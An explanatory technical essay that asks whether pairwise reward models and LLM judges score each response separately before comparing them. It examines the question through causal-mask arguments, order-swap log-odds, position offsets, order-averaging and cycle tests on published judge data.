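# Whether pairwise reward models and language-model judges score each response before comparing

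## The question, and what a judge's architecture allows

A pairwise judge is a language model that takes a prompt and two candidate responses in one input and outputs a preference between them. Some are general-purpose chat models following written instructions, and others are pairwise reward models, trained specifically to pick the better response. Developers use both to evaluate chatbots and to produce preference data for training new ones. The alternative is pointwise scoring, where the judge rates one response with no other in the input. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two formats only by the number of candidates in the input.

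That classification leaves open what happens inside the model. A pairwise judge could score each response and subtract one score from the other, which would make it a pointwise scorer with one extra step. Or it could process the second response from early on as better or worse than the first, without ever forming two separate scores.

### From a prompt to a training label

*RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training reward models that write out their judgments, includes a typical pairwise prompt. The prompt opens with an instruction to act as an impartial judge of two chatbots' answers to a client's question. It then gives the question, Chatbot A's full response, and Chatbot B's full response, with a start line and an end line around each response. It ends with a request for a short critique comparing the two, followed by a single letter, A or B.

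*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an early example of a language model comparing two responses. A user had asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then wanted three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A repeated three times that the money supply would increase, while Assistant B discussed interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, wrote a paragraph on A's faults and a paragraph on B's merits, and concluded that B was more helpful. GPT-4 had both responses in its input before it wrote the first word, so the layout of its critique is poor evidence of whether it assessed each response separately before comparing them.

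The verdict makes B the "chosen" response and A the "rejected" one. Developers collect many such pairs and use them in one of two ways. The first is to train a reward model, a network that outputs a number r for a single response, by raising σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of preference. The trained reward model then scores a chatbot's outputs during reinforcement learning. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot's weights to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

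A judge's bad verdicts carry over to a model trained on them. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a judge's verdicts about LLMBar, a benchmark with an adversarial part in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts were close to random, matching the human label 53% of the time. The trained model reached 46.3% accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs, compared with 82.5% for the same model trained on the human labels. The gap is large, though the test had only 80 items.

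Both training methods, in their standard form, also treat a preference as the difference between two quantities, one for each response. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) points out that a preference need not begin as an absolute score for each response, so a judge need not work this way. If the judge's verdicts do not come from separate scores, a reward model trained on them can only approximate the judge. Ranking 11 responses by comparison also takes 55 pairwise comparisons, or 110 if each pair is judged in both orders, while a judge that actually scores each response separately could in principle rank them with 11 readings.

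### Four hypotheses

Hold the prompt fixed. Call the response shown first x and the response shown second y, and let P be the probability that the judge picks x. The natural measure of the judge's preference is the log-odds

L(x,y) = log [P / (1 − P)].

L is zero when the judge gives x and y equal probability, positive when it favours x and negative when it favours y. A value of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% probability for x. For a model with open weights and a one-letter verdict, L is the model's raw output for "A" minus its raw output for "B" at the position of the verdict letter.

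**Separate scoring** is the most demanding hypothesis. The judge computes one number for each response, independent of the other response, and compares the numbers:

L(x,y) = s(x) − s(y) + b.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) defines preference by the same log-odds and recovers Bradley–Terry as the special case in which the log-odds is a difference of two rewards. The extra term b is an offset for position bias, a preference for a response because of its place in the input. This bias differs a lot between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates one position parameter for each judge, about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, where negative values mean the judge leans towards the response shown second.

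Because of the offset, a judge that scores each response separately can still change its verdict when the order changes, so a flipped verdict does not prove that the judge is comparing the responses. Suppose s(x) exceeds s(y) by 0.2 and b is 0.3. With x first, L is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and x wins. With y first, L is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 and y wins. Running both orders and averaging the preference for a given response (order-averaging) removes the offset here, since half of L(x,y) − L(y,x) is s(x) − s(y).

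Consistency across reply orders is compatible with separate scoring, but it isn't evidence of it either. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) builds a small network g that takes both replies and scores the pair as ½[g(A,B) − g(B,A)]. Swapping the replies always flips the sign, so the network is consistent across orders, but its score can still depend on how the replies relate to each other.

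**Separate encoding** keeps the independence and gives up the single number. The judge represents each response by a list of numbers u, perhaps covering accuracy, tone, length and much else, and some function F compares the lists later:

L(x,y) = F(u(x), u(y)).

Such a judge could decide on accuracy whenever one response contains an error, and on tone when neither does. There may be no way to score each response individually that reproduces these choices, and for some F the preferences are even cyclic. But the equation alone doesn't restrict what a judge can do, because u could be a verbatim copy of the text, and then every judge satisfies it. Separate encoding is only a meaningful claim if it is about the model's internals. It then means that, up to some stage, the model processes each response into something useful for judging without any influence from the other response.

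**One-sided comparison** drops the symmetry. The judge assesses x alone and assesses y in the light of x:

L(x,y) = s(x) − s(y given x) + b.

A long answer might be judged thorough after a curt one but padded after a complete one. Separate scoring is the special case in which s(y given x) equals s(y) for every x. The equation for L alone can't show how the judge scores responses, because it fits any L if s(x) is set to zero and the other term accounts for all of L. To test it, researchers need an independent measure of s(x), such as a reading from the model's activations over the first response, and evidence that the verdict relies on that reading.

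**Interleaved comparison** is the least demanding account. The model encodes and compares the responses together through its layers, without first forming a finished assessment of each. For example, while encoding y's second sentence, the model might detect that the sentence contradicts something in x, and that contradiction would affect how it encodes everything afterward.

The ordering by strength is not strict in the middle, because neither separate encoding nor one-sided comparison is a special case of the other. Separate encoding prevents x from affecting how y is encoded, but it allows many numbers for each response. One-sided comparison reduces x to one number but lets x affect how the judge evaluates y.

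### What the causal mask settles

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The model's layers, often several dozen, each read the residual stream and add to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. For a judge, that token can be the verdict.

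Most current chat models are decoder-only, so a causal mask prevents each position from attending to any later position. In an example input, the instructions and the question fill positions 1 to 100, response x fills 101 to 300, response y fills 301 to 500, and the verdict comes after position 520.

1. Before the first layer, the vector at each position reflects only the token there, and in some designs its place in the sequence.
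2. In layer 1, attention at position 250, in the middle of x, can draw on positions 1 to 250. None of them belongs to y. The feed-forward network brings in nothing from elsewhere. After layer 1, then, the states over x contain no trace of y.
3. Layer 2 draws on the layer-1 states at positions 1 to 250, which are free of y, so its own output is free of y. The same argument carries up through every layer to the last.
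4. At position 301, the first token of y, attention can draw on all of x, and it can do so in layer 1. The states over y can depend on x from the first attention layer on.
5. Position 520 can draw on both responses.

Replacing y with any other text leaves every activation over x unchanged. This follows from the arithmetic, so it needs no experiment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that the causal mask and the encoding of positions are the only parts of a transformer that make its output depend on the order of the documents in its input. Zheng and colleagues had already suspected that position bias comes partly from the left-to-right design and partly from the training data.

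The mask limits how a judge can compare x and y, but it doesn't determine whether the judge scores each response first. It guarantees that the states over x are independent of y, but not that they contain an assessment of x. The model might store what x claims and leave all evaluation to later positions. The mask also allows the states over y to depend on x, but a trained model could attend to x very little at those positions. All four hypotheses therefore remain possible for a decoder-only judge, although interleaved comparison would be one-sided because it could occur only over y or after it.

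The states over response x differ from those of a pointwise scorer. In the *RM-OPD* prompt, the statement that two chatbots are competing comes before either response, so the model can encode x as one half of a comparison from x's first token.

A judge that writes a critique before its verdict has hundreds of token positions at which to reassess x in light of y, because the critique's tokens come after both responses and can draw on both. If the judge must give its letter immediately, it has only the few positions between the end of y and the verdict. Results from one setup may therefore not carry over to the other.

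### Two meanings of "before"

In the question of whether a judge scores each response before comparing them, "before" could refer to token order or to layer order. Response x comes before response y in the prompt, but a transformer processes all positions of a finished prompt in parallel, one layer at a time, so it does not finish processing x before it starts on y.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a clear rating of x forms over x's last tokens at layer 20. Attention can carry that rating to y's tokens or to the verdict position only from layer 21 onward, because each layer can use only the output of earlier layers. At layer 5, the computation over y's tokens can use only the layer-4 states of x, which do not yet contain the rating. The judge could therefore compare the two texts in detail at layer 5, fifteen layers before the rating forms, even if the rating does not depend on y at all.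 So finding a score for x over x's tokens does not show that the comparison came after it.

A claim about what comes first must therefore specify both a position and a layer. Researchers usually give the layer as relative depth, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, which puts layer 20 of 32 at about 0.6.

A judge that writes a critique can finish assessing one response before it starts comparing the two. Once it has written "Response A contains an error", those words become input to the network's first layer, and every layer at every later position can use them.

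### Probes, patching and steering

Experiments on model internals mostly use three techniques. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity, such as the quality of a response, from a model's activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. The two runs might differ, for instance, in the first response. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations h at some layer, h′ = h + αv, and measures how the output changes as the strength α grows or changes sign.

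These methods support different conclusions. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a preference can be decoded from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. They establish the first two for their judges and leave the third open. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly limit what they infer from steering. They found directions that raise or lower a judge's scores, while random directions of equal size had roughly a tenth of the effect or less. They conclude that the directions are sufficient to move the scores, but do not claim that the judge ordinarily relies on them.

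If a probe can read a quality score for each response, the judge has the information needed to score them separately, but it might not use that information to reach its verdict. Patching tests this more directly, but its results can be ambiguous. Suppose activations over y, copied from a run with a different first response, change the verdict. The model could have assessed y differently in that run. Equally, the positions over y could have been storing information about that run's first response, which the patch carried along.

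### Three designs compared

How much the architecture decides in advance depends on the type of judge.

A scalar reward model takes the prompt and one response and outputs one number. Comparing two responses requires running the model twice and subtracting one score from the other. The model therefore scores each response separately by construction, and b is zero because the responses have no order. This is still true when the model is trained on preference pairs. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) observes that reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback use the pairing only in the training loss and still compute each score individually.

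Jiang and colleagues built the opposite. Their ranking module, PairRanker, which became widely known in its released version as PairRM, is by now a historical design, but it shows how little the form of an output can reveal. It uses DeBERTa, an encoder of about 400 million parameters with no causal mask, and feeds it the prompt and both responses as one sequence. Attention runs in both directions, so from the first layer on, each response can influence the encoding of the other. A marker token precedes each of the three segments. The module joins the final vector of the prompt's marker to that of each response's marker in turn, and a small network turns each combination into a score. The model's confidence that x is better is then one score minus the other, which looks exactly like separate scoring. But both scores are specific to the pair, so the formula is really

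s(x given y) − s(y given x).

A response's score can change when it is paired with a different response. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses during training because the position encodings made the order matter.

PairRanker's developers argued that small differences between good responses are hard to grade in isolation, and their results fit the argument. PairRanker's rankings had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's, against 0.41 for the best ranker that scored responses one at a time. But the rankers also differed in their training, so reading both responses together may not explain the whole gap. Even if it did, that would show that comparing helps, but not that a decoder-only judge compares in the same way.

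The prompted decoder-only judge falls between these designs. Like PairRM, it takes both responses as input, but its attention mask allows influence only from x to y. A pairwise reward model built on a decoder-only network has the same constraint however it is trained, though training might change how much the model uses that influence.

A limited search found no interpretability studies from 2025 or 2026 devoted to a trained pairwise reward model. The closest is Mukherjee and Sitaram's study of 50 judges, six of which were built for judging, including JudgeLM, Skywork-Critic and two versions of Prometheus. Their main results pool these six with 44 general models, which makes it hard to tell whether training a model to judge changes its internal computation. They also examine nine scalar reward models, but the question of whether a model scores each response before comparing does not arise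 for those.

Most research on the internals of reward models has studied that scalar type. *reward-lens* (2026) adapts the standard interpretability tools to models that end in a single reward number and tests them on two such models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for why a reward model scored one response above another. Work on prompted judges also tends to study pointwise scoring. Xu and colleagues study judges that grade one answer from 1 to 10. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces the components behind a judge's ratings, and Mukherjee and Sitaram classify it as pointwise too. Internal evidence about trained pairwise reward models therefore has to come largely by analogy from prompted judges, and the analogy is weakest where training on comparisons could have taught a model to compare earlier.

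## Swapping the order of the two responses

The easiest experiment on a pairwise judge is to run it twice on the same two responses, once with A first and once with B first, and see whether the verdict changes. This is the usual way to measure position bias, and it requires no access to the judge's activations. But the log-odds from the two runs are much more useful evidence about how the judge works than a changed verdict.

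### What the two log-odds add up to

Under separate scoring, the two runs give

L(A,B) = s(A) − s(B) + b

L(B,A) = s(B) − s(A) + b.

When the two are added, the scores cancel:

L(A,B) + L(B,A) = 2b.

Separate scoring therefore predicts the same sum for every pair of responses.

If s(A) = 1.0, s(B) = 0.6 and b = 0.7, the log-odds that the first response wins are 1.1 with A first and 0.3 with B first. Both are positive, so whichever response comes first wins, even though the scores don't change. If s(A) is 2.0 instead, the log-odds are 2.1 and −0.7, and A wins in both orders. Counting verdicts would mark the first pair as inconsistent and the second as consistent, although the judge computed its verdicts the same way for both pairs and the two log-odds sum to 1.4 in each case.

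One-sided comparison gives a different sum:

L(A,B) + L(B,A) = 2b + [s(A) − s(A given B)] + [s(B) − s(B given A)].

Each bracket is the amount a response's score drops when the judge reads it second. Suppose B contains an error that is easy to miss until the judge has read A, so that B scores 0.6 alone but only 0.1 after A. If s(A) stays at 1.0, the log-odds are 1.6 with A first and 0.3 with B first, and their sum rises from 1.4 to 1.9. Interleaved comparison can also make the sum vary from pair to pair.

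A sum that varies with the content of the pair is evidence against the simple model, but a constant sum doesn't establish that model. Half the sum is the effect of order on that pair, and half the difference, ½[L(A,B) − L(B,A)], is the preference with that effect removed. The swap-sum test measures only the effect of order, so a judge that compared the responses sentence by sentence and added a fixed bonus for first place would still pass it.

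The sum can still vary when a judge scores each response separately. Suppose the judge subtracts two separate scores and adds b = 0.7, but its output layer can't produce log-odds above 3 or below −3. For a pair whose scores differ by 3.0, the log-odds in the two orders should be 3.7 and −2.3. The judge outputs 3 and −2.3, so the sum drops from 1.4 to 0.7. With this kind of distortion, the sum depends only on the size of the gap between the scores, so different sums for pairs with the same gap would be stronger evidence that the judge compares the responses.

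### Fitted offsets for three judges

*BayesJudge* reports swap results for individual judges. It samples 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 judged pairs in both orders at temperature 0, which makes a model output its most probable token instead of sampling one. The judges were told to answer with a single letter, A, B, or C for a tie.

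In the statistical model, the log-odds in favour of one fixed response are 2θ + 2β when that response comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second, where θ is the preference for that pair and β is the judge's position parameter. The b in the equation for L is therefore 2β, and positive values mean the judge favours the first response. The last column below is calculated from the counts as a check on the fitted values.

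| Judge | Fitted β | b = 2β | Chose first response both times | Chose second response both times | Other inconsistent pairs | b from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −1.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.29 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −3.34 |

The check uses the swap sum. If a judge samples each verdict independently, its odds of choosing the first response over the second are e^L(A,B) in one order and e^L(B,A) in the other. Multiplying them gives the chance of choosing the first response both times divided by the chance of choosing the second both times:

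e^(L(A,B) + L(B,A)) = e^(2b).

This ratio doesn't depend on the scores, so it should be the same for every pair. Half the logarithm of the pooled ratio gives an estimate of b. For GPT-4o-mini, this estimate is ½ log(27/273) = −1.16, very close to the fitted value. The estimate for Claude-Haiku-4.5 is rough because it depends on a single pair in the first column.

The agreement confirms the sign convention, but it isn't evidence that b is constant, because both estimates come from the same verdicts and the model has only one β per judge. The model also has a separate θ for each pair, so fitting it doesn't test whether the preferences are differences between scores.

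The flips towards the first response are harder to explain with a fixed offset. Suppose b is negative and the verdicts contain no randomness. If A wins when it comes first, then s(A) must exceed s(B) by more than |b|, so A also wins when it comes second. Such a judge should never choose the first response both times. GPT-4o-mini chose the first response both times on 27 pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 38, more than a third of the pairs on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position twice. Either some randomness remained at temperature 0 or the offset changes sign between pairs, and the counts alone don't show which.

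Even if the offset varies, it might vary only between articles. That would be consistent with the equation for L, which holds the prompt fixed, because the prompt here includes the article. SummEval would allow a stricter test. Its 16 summaries of one article make 120 pairs, each in two orders, which gives 240 log-odds. If the judge scores each summary separately, 16 scores and one offset should fit all 240. A limited search found no published test of this kind.

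### GPT-4o-mini and the opposite result

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favours the first response, whereas in *BayesJudge* it favoured the second. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged one pair of answers to each of 29 questions, which covered ten categories including coding, writing and ethics. Each model compared each pair 50 times, sampling at temperature 1.0. Response A won a majority of the comparisons on 21 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge (72%, p = 0.024) and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini (59%, p = 0.458).

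A positive β in one study and a majority for A in the other are both supposed to indicate a lean towards the first response. But it is unclear what "A" means in Yagubyan's data. In the results section, A is the response shown first. However, the method randomises the order across trials, and in the limitations section, A is GPT-4o-mini's own answer and B is GPT-4o's.

If A is a fixed answer and the order was random, the 72% mostly measures how often GPT-4o-mini chooses its own answer, either on merit or out of self-preference. If A is a position, some of the results are hard to believe. On one reasoning question both judges chose B in all 50 trials, so both would have chosen the second position every time, regardless of which answer was there. On several other questions both would have always chosen the first position. If the order was fixed, the effects of position and authorship can't be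 separated. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result.

The study also reports significant position bias for both judges on 24 of the 29 questions, based on a binomial test for each question. A test for departure from an even split would also be significant whenever one answer was clearly better.

The two studies therefore don't establish that GPT-4o-mini's offset changes sign. It could, because the studies differ in task, temperature and prompt wording. Wording alone can change the verdict. When Yagubyan ran both judges on ten questions with two equivalent prompts, the majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases. If b depends on the prompt, the judge could still be scoring the responses separately, since that only requires b to stay the same when the responses change. But developers couldn't then estimate b on one benchmark and use it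 to correct verdicts on another.

The offset might arise without any comparison between responses. The *BayesJudge* prompt always labels the first response Assistant A, so a preference for the letter A would look the same as a preference for first place. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found position bias in six judges that rated a single text by choosing from a list of score options, with no second response to compare.

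### Close calls and random flips

*Judging the Judges* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) is an early large study of position bias, with 15 judges and 22 tasks. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites it for the finding that the bias is largest when the two responses are close in quality. A constant offset b predicts this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that judges switch to a different process when they can't tell the responses apart. If the verdicts contain no randomness, the order changes the winner only when the gap between the scores is smaller than the size of b. If the judge samples its verdicts and b is 0.7, moving A from second to first place raises its chance of winning by 34 percentage points when the scores are equal, 22 points at a gap of 1.4, and 7 points at a gap of 3.0. In all three cases, A's log-odds of winning rise by 1.4.

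Yagubyan also compares easy and hard questions, but defines difficulty by how often the verdict flips. The hard questions are therefore unstable by definition, so the comparison can't test the prediction. A proper test needs an independent measure of the quality gap between the two responses.

More recent studies show that order effects depend on what the judge is asked to assess. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, found an average lean of +0.20 towards the first response for relevance, but only +0.06 for naturalness. *mimeo* (2026), which turns experts' public work into skills for AI agents, used Grok 4.6 as one of its judges. In one experiment, Grok gave the same verdict in both orders on 60% of pairs when judging the quality of advice, and on 93% when judging how well the advice matched the expert's views. In another experiment, the figures were 70% and 72%.

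Neither result shows that b varies. The responses may differ more on some criteria than on others, and the same b would change fewer verdicts where they differ more. The offset b could also depend on the criterion. Counts of verdicts combine the two effects, so separating them would require log-odds.

Random variation can also flip a verdict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judges favour particular model families, shows how to recognise some cases. If a judge has a stable preference and independently chooses its preferred response with probability p in each order, its verdict reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores content and chooses the first response with probability q reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. Under this second model, Gemma chose the first response about 88% of the time, which corresponds to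 a reversal rate of about 79%. Llama and Qwen had reversal rates below 50%, which either noise or a milder position bias could explain.

If a judge can call a tie, it has three possible verdicts, so random variation can make its verdicts on the two orders disagree up to two-thirds of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Random variation around a stable preference could explain every figure except Llama's.

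Repeating the same input measures the noise directly. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but a position bias of 0.192, one of the largest among the 16 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Their order effects are therefore systematic. A fixed offset b would produce this result, but so would an offset that depends on the pair.

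### What averaging and training repair

Under separate scoring, averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes b completely. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that averaging the probabilities removes it only approximately. In the earlier example, A wins with probability 75% when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. The average is 58.8%, while the score gap of 0.4 alone would give 59.9%.

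The loss grows with the offset. With the same gap and b = −4.7, the average is 50.4%, so a real preference looks almost like a tie. Researchers who could see only sampled verdicts would find the response shown first winning about 13 times in 1,000 when it is A and about 6 times when it is B. They would need thousands of calls to measure the preference reliably.

Averaging probabilities can also make a judge that scores each response separately fail a test of separate scoring. Cai and colleagues show that when b is not zero, log-odds calculated from averaged probabilities are generally not differences between one set of scores, even if the judge's original log-odds are such differences plus an offset. The discrepancy is small when b is small, and averaging never changes which response the judge prefers.

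Cai and colleagues also collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders, and their model has the same form as the equation for L. But on these data it assigns scores to the 5 to 20 chatbots in each benchmark, not to individual responses. A good fit would show that the judges' preferences between chatbots are consistent overall, but not that a judge scores each response separately before comparing.

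When only verdicts are available, a common rule is to record no preference if swapping the two responses changes which one the judge prefers. *Who Judges Matters* points out that this removes verdicts based purely on position but also weakens genuine preferences. In the *BayesJudge* data, the rule would erase Claude-Haiku-4.5's preference on at least 794 pairs.

Even averaging the log-odds does not remove comparison. Under one-sided comparison, the averaged preference is

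½[s(A) + s(A given B)] − ½[s(B) + s(B given A)].

Each response gets the average of its scores when read first and when read second. In the example where B's score falls from 0.6 to 0.1 after A, the averaged preference for A is 0.65, but the scores formed without comparison differ by only 0.4, so part of the effect of comparison remains. Biases that don't depend on order, such as a preference for longer responses, also remain. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while humans did so in 60.2%.

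Training on swapped pairs is the other common fix. Developers include each pair in both orders and switch the position label, so that the same response wins both times. A model that fits these labels perfectly has L(A,B) = −L(B,A), so the two values sum to zero. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a related method that rewards a judge during reinforcement learning for giving consistent verdicts across orders. Both methods can correct order effects that depend on the content of the pair, which subtracting a single b cannot do. However, they don't guarantee consistency on prompts unlike the training data.

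The swap-sum test also cannot distinguish the hypotheses for pairwise reward models trained on both orders, since all of the hypotheses allow a sum of zero for every pair. Any remaining evidence has to come from the averaged preferences or from the model's internals, including the attention heads that carry position bias and the effects of changing which response can attend to which.

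## Cycles, and verdicts that disagree with separate scores

A third response makes a stricter test possible, and the test works even for judges that training has made consistent across orders. Write D(A,B) for the order-averaged preference for A over B, ½[L(A,B) − L(B,A)]. Under separate scoring this equals s(A) − s(B), and adding a second comparison cancels the middle response:

D(A,B) + D(B,C) = [s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] = D(A,C).

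If D(A,B) is 0.4 and D(B,C) is 0.7, then D(A,C) must be 1.1. In probabilities, a judge that prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 67% of the time must prefer A to C 75% of the time.

Therefore, D(A,B) + D(B,C) + D(C,A) = 0. Three positive numbers can't add up to zero, so a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A isn't subtracting separate scores. Researchers call such a loop a cycle, and call preferences non-transitive if no ranking can reproduce them.

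### What the three-response test can establish

A judge can break the sum rule without producing a cycle, but this is weaker evidence against separate scoring than a cycle is. Suppose log-odds are capped at 3, as in the swap-test example. If A beats B by 2.0 and B beats C by 2.0, then A beats C by 3 instead of 4.0. A distortion like this changes the size of a preference but not its direction, so it can't create a cycle.

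If a judge passes the test for every triple, a set of scores exists that reproduces every averaged preference. For any reference response R, the differences between the scores s(X) = D(X,R) do this. But the judge may not have computed them. For example, a judge could score the first response alone and then lower the second response's score by half of the first one's, so that s(y given x) = s(y) − ½s(x). This is one-sided comparison, yet the averaged preference is 1.25[s(A) − s(B)], which satisfies the sum rule exactly. The swap sum reveals the dependence because it equals 2b + ½[s(A) + s(B)], which varies between pairs.

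The test also needs both orders of every pair. Suppose A, B and C have separate scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the offset b is 0.7. If the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, the log-odds for the first response are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which looks like a cycle even though the judge is only subtracting scores and adding a constant.

### Noise and ties can look like cycles

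If a judge tosses a fair coin for each pair among three responses, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so it produces a cycle 25% of the time. A judge with separate scores, no position bias and sampled verdicts also produces cycles, but less often. A single round of its verdicts is cyclic 22% of the time when the score gaps between neighbouring responses are 0.4, and about 3% of the time when they are 2.0.

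Repeating the round separates these accidents from real cycles. For such a judge, the chance of the loop "A over B, B over C, C over A", divided by the chance of the reverse loop, is

e^(D(A,B) + D(B,C) + D(C,A)) = e^0 = 1.

Sampling noise therefore produces cycles equally often in both directions. If one direction is consistently more common, the judge's underlying preferences break the sum rule. Researchers who can read the log-odds directly can add up the three values instead of repeating the comparisons.

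Separate scoring with an offset can also produce a pattern of ties that most measures of non-transitivity count as a violation. Many studies record a tie when the verdict changes with the order of the responses. Suppose A scores 0.5 above B, B scores 0.5 above C, and the offset b is 0.7. A then ties with B, and B ties with C, because each gap is smaller than the offset. The gap between A and C is 1.0, so A beats C in both orders. The measures count this as a violation because they assume that two responses that tie with a third should tie with each other.

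### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature 0. Both are old models now, but the study reports its counts in unusual detail. The responses came from 20 chatbots answering the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers them to one fixed baseline. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and then counted the instructions on which the three outcomes were non-transitive. (Two of the 14 patterns on their published list are actually transitive, but rates this low suggest a misprint.)

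They chose four sets of three chatbots based on how far apart the three were on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The table gives the percentage of non-transitive instructions with and without the tie band. Without the band, almost no comparison can end in a tie, so the instructions that are still non-transitive are essentially full cycles.

| Gap between first and second chatbot, then second and third | GPT-4-Turbo, tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
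|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large, small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Small, large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Small, small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

Most of the non-transitivity disappears when the tie band is removed. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of instructions with non-transitive verdicts falls from about one in five to at most one in fifty. This judge's position bias is so strong that many of its averaged probabilities fall inside the band, as they would for a judge that scored each response separately but had a large position offset.

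The full cycles are harder to dismiss, but there are few. GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 on the 805 instructions in the closest set and 2 in the most spread-out set. Xu and colleagues attribute the cycles partly to criteria that shift between pairs when the responses are similar, as in rock-paper-scissors. Leftover randomness would also cause more cycles among similar responses, because it reverses small gaps most easily. Repeating the comparisons in each cyclic triple many times would show which explanation is right.

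To measure the role of position bias, Xu and colleagues separated the instructions on which all three preferences stayed on the same side of 0.5 when the response order changed. In the closest set, 217 of the 805 instructions met this condition for GPT-4-Turbo. One of these was cyclic, compared with 22 of the other 588. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, position affected at least one preference on more than 96% of instructions. Non-transitive cases also became more common as the total difference between the two orders grew.

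Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but isn't the only cause. In the closest set, only one instruction supports the claim that there are other causes. Position bias plausibly contributes to non-transitivity involving ties, but it can't produce a full cycle once the two orders are averaged if it acts as an offset that is the same in both orders of a pair. This holds even if the offset differs from pair to pair. The 22 cycles may simply occur where verdicts are close, since close verdicts are also the ones that flip with order.

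The study's second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, uses the strength of each preference. It predicts the win rate for each pair from the other two pairs under Bradley–Terry and measures the distance between the predicted and observed rates. GPT-4-Turbo's values ran from 0.112 to 0.143 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0.259 to 0.265. But a judge that scores each response separately and adds a position offset would also get a positive value, because in a single order the offset cancels out of the prediction but stays in the observed rate. Averaging the probabilities across both orders first doesn't fully solve this, as Cai and colleagues showed. GPT-3.5-Turbo's high values may therefore be mostly position bias.

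Xu and colleagues propose fixing this with a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot plays every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into one rating per chatbot. With a correction for response length, the ranking's Spearman correlation with the human votes in Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also describe a version that matches a new chatbot only against opponents of similar strength, which takes about 5 matches instead of 19 on a leaderboard of 20. Both versions make the ranking less dependent on the choice of baseline, but neither changes the judge. Bradley–Terry assigns each chatbot one number whether or not the judge used such numbers to compare responses.

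### More recent judges

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests newer models, including GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro, on 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, for 30 verdicts per question. The main measure of non-transitivity is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. In the harder half of the benchmark, where one model wrote all six answers, this number averaged 4.08 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat.

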